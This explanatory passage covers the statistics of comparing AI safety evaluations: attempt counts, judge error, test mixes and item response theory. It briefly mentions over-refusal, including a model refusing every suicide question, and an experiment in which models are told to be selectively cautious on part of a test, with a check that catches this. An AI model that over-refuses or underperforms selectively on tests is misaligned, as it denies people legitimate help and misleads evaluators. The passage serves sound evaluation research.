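When failures are rare, putting an upper limit of p on the failure rate takes about 3/p tests with no failures, whereas detecting that the rate has halved from p takes about 37/p tests of each model. Detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% therefore takes about 37,000 tests per model. Kaur's calculation treats the two models' results as independent, but giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of tests needed. If the new model failed only prompts that the old one also failed, about 1,300 shared prompts would be enough to detect the fall from 1% to 0.5%. Less overlap would require more prompts.

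A clean result can be hard to distinguish statistically from one with a few failures. If one model passes all of 100 tests and another fails five of a separate 100, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.059, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold. If both models pass everything, there is no observed difference to test.

Two clean results can still support a claim that two models are practically the same. If each model passes 300 independent tests, neither failure rate is likely to be above 1%, so the models satisfy an equivalence test with a margin of 1 percentage point. That may be enough for failures that do little harm. But one model could have a failure rate of 0.5% and the other 0.01%, and that fiftyfold difference would matter a great deal if each failure were a catastrophe.

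## When batteries differ in content, attempts or grading

Intervals, shrinkage and upper bounds help when batteries differ in size, but not when they contain different kinds of tests, allow different numbers of attempts or use different judges. In those cases, running more tests makes a wrong answer look more certain without correcting it.

Suppose models H and J are equally safe, and each fails 10% of hard tests and 1% of easy ones. A tester gives H a battery that is 80% hard and J a battery that is 20% hard. H's overall failure rate will be about 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%, or 8.2%, and J's will be about 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%.

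| Tests per model | Observed rates | Relative risk | 95% interval for the relative risk | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.2% and 2.8% | 2.9 | 1.9–4.5 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 8.2% and 2.8% | 2.9 | 2.6–3.3 | 16.7 |

The true relative risk is 1, but the larger batteries give even stronger evidence against that value than the smaller ones. Unlike with models A and B, the effect size is also wrong, so using it instead of a significance score won't help.

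Real batteries can differ by this much. Claude Opus 4.6's hijacking rate was 0% in the coding environment and 17.8% in the graphical interface. If a battery had 80% of its tests in the graphical interface and the rest in the coding environment, the model's failure rate would be about 14%. With only 20% in the graphical interface, it would be less than 4%.

### Reweighting to a common mix

If the tester has recorded which tests were hard, the repair is simple. Calculate each model's failure rate separately for each type of test, then average those rates with the same weights for every model:

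reweighted rate = Σ w × (failure rate on tests of that type)

where the weights w add up to 1. With equal weights for hard and easy tests, the two models come out the same:

| | Hard tests | Easy tests | Observed overall | Reweighted, half hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model H | 80 of 800 | 2 of 200 | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| Model J | 20 of 200 | 8 of 800 | 2.8% | 5.5% |

The standard error has to change as well:

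standard error = √( Σ w² × p̂(1 − p̂) / n ), with p̂ and n taken separately for each type

This gives 0.6 percentage points for H and 1.1 for J. J's estimate is less precise because half of it now depends on only 200 hard tests. Its 1,000 tests give about the same precision as 430 tests from a battery that was half hard to begin with. The 95% interval for the difference between the models is −2.4 to 2.4 points, so the corrected comparison is fair but imprecise.

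The choice of weights didn't matter for H and J because they have the same failure rate on each type of test. It can matter a great deal for models with different weaknesses:

| | Hard tests | Easy tests | Mix with 80% hard | Mix with 20% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model L | 12% | 1% | 9.8% | 3.2% |
| Model M | 8% | 3% | 7.0% | 4.0% |

L is worse than M if more than a third of the tests are hard, and better if fewer are. Neither ranking is correct in general. A company should use weights that match the requests it expects, and a tester who doesn't know what requests to expect should publish the rates for each type of test. Any average over tasks, including the one behind CAISI's "12 times more likely", contains such weights, even if nobody chose them deliberately.

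Reweighting also can't supply results for a type of test that one of the models never took. VentureBeat compared how four developers' 2026 safety documents cover prompt injection, another name for the planted instructions used in agent hijacking. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in four kinds of setting, including a browser evaluation with 129 environments. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 only on its connections to outside services. Meta used a public set of 97 agent tasks, and Google published no injection test. These results have no shared categories to reweight.

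Two testers can also use the same label for different things. If the "hard" prompts in one battery are harder than those in the other, reweighting will leave part of the artefact in place, and testers cannot detect it from the failure counts.

### One attempt or 392

Tests of resistance to attack usually report an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the figure is normally the share of harmful goals the attacker achieves, not the share of attacks that work. This figure therefore rises when the tester allows more attempts at each goal.

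They set two conditions for comparing such rates. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing, and each rate must measure its own quantity accurately. Their analogy for breaking the first condition is a medical study that compares three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one, a flaw that a larger sample would not fix.

Their main example comes from a 2023 paper that tested one model, Llama 2 13B, in two ways. One method had a success rate of 0.89 and the other 0.31, and the paper concluded that the first was more effective. But the 0.89 counted a prompt as a success if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the 0.31 was based on a single response per prompt. (This simplifies the procedure slightly. A separate scoring model chose which of the 392 responses to judge, which Chouldechova and colleagues found makes only a modest difference.)

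If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p at 1% and m at 392, this is 98%, so a method that hardly ever works can score higher than one that works a third of the time. If each rate came from 100 prompts, the z-score for the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 would be 8.4. That would be strong evidence of a difference, but the counting rule alone could produce that difference.

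Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a study of 17 attack methods. Each method had about 50 attempts per prompt, while the baseline, which used the prompts unaltered, had one. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time. When the researchers gave it 50 attempts too, with different sampling settings, it reached 83%. The best method had a reported rate of 88%, though a different judge graded it.

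The formula suggests an easy correction, which is to convert every result to the same number of attempts. This rarely works, because p varies from prompt to prompt. Consider two more invented models:

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model R fails 3% of the time on every prompt | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| Model S fails 60% of the time on a tenth of prompts and never on the rest | 6% | 10% | 10% |

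S looks twice as bad as R after one attempt but almost ten times better after 100. This reversal can't be predicted from the single-attempt rates alone. In their own experiments, Chouldechova and colleagues found that some changes to a model's sampling settings left the single-response rate at around 20% but raised the rate for 49 responses, because the same average risk was spread over more prompts.

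According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula, which assumes independent attempts with a constant 4.7% success rate, predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. This is close for ten attempts but far too high for 100, probably because some of the test scenarios are much harder to breach than others.

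Reversals like the one between R and S also happen in practice. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) found that attack methods that did worse on the first attempt could overtake others as the number of attempts grew. In Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, one method led another by 32 percentage points on a small open-weight model, then trailed it by 50 after the researchers changed the number of attempts. They also changed how one method organised its attempts, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

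A comparison with unequal attempts can still be valid if the model found to be safer faced more attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, and 3.1% for a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's single-attempt rate can't exceed its 15-attempt rate, so Opus 5 must also have the lower observed rate for single attempts. With 15 attempts each, the rates were 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a relative risk of 10, but for single attempts the relative risk is known only to be at least 1.5.

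The best practice is to choose several numbers of attempts before the evaluation and publish the attack success rate for each, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends. Anthropic does this for Opus 4.8 on one benchmark, with results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, whereas VentureBeat found only a single score for GPT-5.5. Readers can then use the figure that fits their situation. A company whose agent will occasionally meet a malicious web page can use the single-attempt rate, but one that expects a determined attacker needs the rate for many attempts. VentureBeat reports that for Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, the rate was 57.1% by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards.

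### Two equally safe systems, scored 46% and 60%

Two models can face the same prompts with the same number of attempts and still get different scores because of the judge. Let t be the share of real failures that the judge flags and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is p, the observed rate will on average be

t × p + f × (1 − p)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. One system scores 46% and the other 60%. For these figures to hold, the judge's errors must be as follows:

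| | True rate | Failures flagged (t) | Safe responses wrongly flagged (f) | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 50% | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Second system | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |

The judge is equally accurate on both systems, but it is more likely to flag the second system's responses. With 1,000 tests each, the z-score for the difference would be about 6.3. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy, as many papers do, would not reveal the problem.

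This can easily happen when models have different styles. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for attacks on Claude Haiku and 40% for attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT reversed the order, with rates of 64% and 36%.

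If t and f are known for each model, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

p = (observed rate − f) / (t − f)

For the two systems above, this is (46 − 16)/60 and (60 − 30)/60, or 50% in both cases. The correction is much less reliable when failures are rare. Suppose two models have true failure rates of 2% and 1%, and the judge flags 90% of each model's failures and 3% of its safe responses. The observed rates will be 4.7% and 3.9%, so the relative risk falls from 2 to 1.2, because most of the flagged responses are safe.

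To correct this, the tester needs a precise value for f. If people check 200 safe responses and find that the judge wrongly flagged six, the exact interval for f is 1.1% to 6.4%. The first model's corrected rate would be about 4% at the lower end and negative at the upper end. Having people read every flagged response is usually better, and there would be only about 47 of these in 1,000 tests. This removes the false alarms but does not find the failures that the judge missed.

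Collecting more responses to each prompt makes at least one false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, independently each time, and the tester collects 100 responses to each prompt, 63% of prompts will have at least one false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 responses to each of 50 harmful requests from a small open-weight model. A check that counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success found at least one success for all 50 requests. A language model with detailed grading instructions found at least one for 50% of the requests, and one of the researchers, reading the responses informally, put the figure at about 42%. Some of the responses that the phrase check counted as successes were incoherent.

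Sometimes the judge applies the rule correctly but the rule is a poor one. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test for banned political uses. They judged that only one prompt clearly called for an answer that would break the developer's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. A model could therefore get a high failure rate for being helpful. The opposite mistake is to treat every refusal as safe. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that a model that refuses every question about suicide could do well on a refusal-based test while failing to direct anyone to help.

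### Twelve prompts for one judge

When the judge is a language model, its instructions matter as well. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, April 2026) measured how much. Six models responded once to each of 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the same responses under 12 different prompts. Half of the prompts asked for an overall verdict and half for a claim-by-claim assessment. Within each half, only some prompts told the judge it was a safety expert. All 12 used the same definition of harm.

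| Model | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |

For DeepSeek V3, the ordinary 95% intervals around the two extremes would be roughly 10% to 17% and 33% to 42%. They do not overlap, even though the responses are identical. An interval based on the number of tests accounts only for chance in which requests were included in the battery. Most of the variation came from small differences in wording, not from the form of the verdict or the expert role.

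The rankings were more stable than the rates. DeepSeek V3 had the highest failure rate under all 12 prompts, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for it. Only two pairs of models switched order. GLM-5 usually did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but better under two prompts, and Claude usually did worse than Kimi K2.5 but better under one.

Zhang also redrew the 400 requests at random 1,000 times and counted how often a pair's order differed between at least two of the prompts. This happened in 83.6% of the redraws for GLM-5 and Claude, and 67.9% for Kimi and Claude. GPT-4.1 swapped places with Kimi in 55.8% and with MiniMax in 51.5%, though Zhang describes MiniMax's position as stable. These last two figures are less serious than they look, because each pair had tied under one of the prompts, and a tie will break the other way in about half of redraws.

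Effect sizes varied more across prompts than the models' ranking did. DeepSeek V3's relative risk compared with GPT-4.1 ranged from 3.9 to 7.2 depending on the prompt, so a reader could trust that DeepSeek V3 was worse, but not a single figure for how many times worse.

Most of the disagreement was about copyright. The failure rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 percentage points depending on the judge's instructions, while no other category's rate varied by more than 5.4. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the battery. If their share had been smaller, the benchmark would have looked much less sensitive to those instructions.

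Zhang had no human verdicts to show which prompt was most accurate, and the judge graded its own model's responses along with the others. Publishing the range of results across several judge prompts, as Zhang suggests, would show readers how much of a gap depends on the prompt's wording, but it would not reveal an error that all the prompts share.

### Putting different tests on one scale

Reweighting requires every model to have taken some tests of each type. Item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, can manage with less because it estimates a difficulty for each individual test. In the usual version, the probability that a model responds safely is

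P(safe) = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−a(θ − b)) )

Here θ is the model's level of safety, which the theory calls its ability. The difficulty, b, is the level at which a model would pass the test half the time. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the test separates models just above that level from models just below it. The software estimates all three from a table of which models passed which tests.

Models H and J both have odds of failing of 1 to 9 on a hard test and 1 to 99 on an easy one, so their odds of failing are 11 times as high on a hard test. With a set to 1, the difference in difficulty is the natural logarithm of 11, or about 2.4. After adjusting for this difference, the method gives H and J the same θ, whatever the mix of tests in their batteries.

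The method can also predict how a model that has taken only easy tests would do on hard ones. If the model fails 3% of the easy tests, its odds of failure are 3 to 97. Multiplying by 11 gives odds of about 0.34, or a predicted failure rate of 25% on hard tests. This prediction is useful only if hard tests affect the model much as they affect the others, which easy tests alone can't establish.

Estimating the tests' difficulties requires either that the models have some tests in common or that other models have taken tests from both batteries. If H and J had taken entirely separate tests that no other model had taken, and nobody had labelled the tests, it would be impossible to tell whether one model was safer or its battery was easier.

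Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the method to six safety benchmarks. On one of them, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, and the method spread these models over a wide range of θ, from 1.19 to 6.06. They present this as extra resolution among the safest models, but much of it comes from the logarithmic scale. Scores of 95.7% and 99.9% look close, but on 1,000 prompts they mean 43 failures and one failure, a relative risk of 43. An ordinary ratio of failure rates would also have shown this difference, and that the better model's position depends on a single failure.

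### Eight benchmarks, two or three kinds of safety

In the largest study of this kind, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected responses from up to 192 models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 questions in all. Five of the benchmarks mainly test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The others cover truthfulness, health-related requests and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests that look harmful). The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for common factors behind the eight abilities in the 134 models with complete scores.

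Three factors accounted for 77% of the variation between models, compared with 47% for a single factor. The researchers called the first factor "refusal strictness". Models that did well on two of the harmful-request benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, tended to do badly on the over-refusal benchmark. The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to the first. The third, contextual harm, linked the health benchmark with another set of harmful requests. Two factors explained 69% of the variation, and one of the statistical criteria supported using two, so the researchers' firm conclusion is only that there is more than one factor.

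A model that refuses more of everything will gain on some safety benchmarks and lose on others. On any leaderboard that averages these benchmarks, its score therefore depends on how many of each kind are included, and the ranking depends on the weights, as it did for models L and M.

The study also found that three tests of 25 questions, under 2% of the total, were enough to estimate the three abilities in models that the researchers had set aside. Random sets of the same size did nearly as well for two of the three abilities, so the other 98% of questions can also separate models. The random sets' rankings correlated with the full results at 0.90 for refusal strictness and 0.87 for contextual harm, compared with 0.94 and 0.89 for the chosen questions. Choosing the questions made a large difference only for truthfulness, where it raised the correlation from 0.67 to 0.83. The estimated scores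 were typically off by 0.04 to 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too much to tell a 1% failure rate from a 3% one.

Linking models in this way relies on several assumptions:

- A question must be equally difficult for all models of the same ability. A developer that has trained its model on a public benchmark breaks this assumption, because the questions become easier for that model alone.
- Each benchmark must measure mainly one thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by fitting a model that let questions depend on several abilities, and reached similar conclusions.
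- The judge must treat all the models alike. Otherwise its errors become part of the estimated abilities. On HarmBench, the researchers suspect that a lenient judge gave even weak models a minimum chance of passing some questions.
- There must be enough models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of each question. When the researchers split their models in half, the 25 questions that seemed most discriminating on HarmBench in one half kept only 38% of that discrimination in the other. Starting beliefs that pulled extreme values in, much as shrinkage does for failure rates, raised this to 76%.

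The method can partly check its own results, because a model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones doesn't fit the expected pattern. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told some models to be extra cautious in only part of a test. The check caught about 90% or more of these cases, while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. When the instruction applied to the whole test, the check caught only 35%, since a model that is cautious throughout looks like a safer one.

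### Rerunning every model on the same tests

The tester can avoid most of these assumptions by running all the models on the same prompts, with the same number of attempts and the same judge. The mix of tests is then identical, and a paired test can use the overlap in failures to detect smaller gaps. The August study strengthens the case for rerunning. Once its short tests reached 50 questions, randomly selected questions estimated scores as well as or better than questions chosen to suit each model on five of the eight benchmarks. If a random sample of shared questions is good enough for a rough ranking, it is cheaper and easier to defend than a statistical link between old results.

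Running the models at the same time also helps. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent the truthfulness questions to one hosted model twice, two months apart. Its graded results differed on 33.6% of the questions, compared with about 2% from ordinary variation, so the model behind that name had probably changed. Someone who only added a new model's results to a table of old ones would not notice such a change.

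Rerunning isn't always possible, because developers withdraw old models, some batteries are confidential, and a contest with hundreds of human attackers is hard to repeat. In these cases, linking is worth the effort if the batteries share enough tests or models. When choosing between two models that are both available, there seems to be little reason to prefer linking to rerunning.

Problems with attempts and judges can sometimes be fixed without new runs. If the tester saved every response, a new judge can grade them, and anyone can recalculate the rate for a smaller number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because published records were rarely detailed enough for this.

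Shared tests do not remove judge error, as the systems that scored 46% and 60% show. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model. According to Ryan, Anthropic recommended checking AI graders against human experts and documenting the test set-up, in a paper that Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* dates to 13 November 2026. Checking the judge is manageable when failures are common. People would need to grade about 140 safe responses from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting that a judge wrongly flags 16% of one system's safe responses and 30% of the other's. Half of the responses in that example are failures, so people would need to read about 280 per system.
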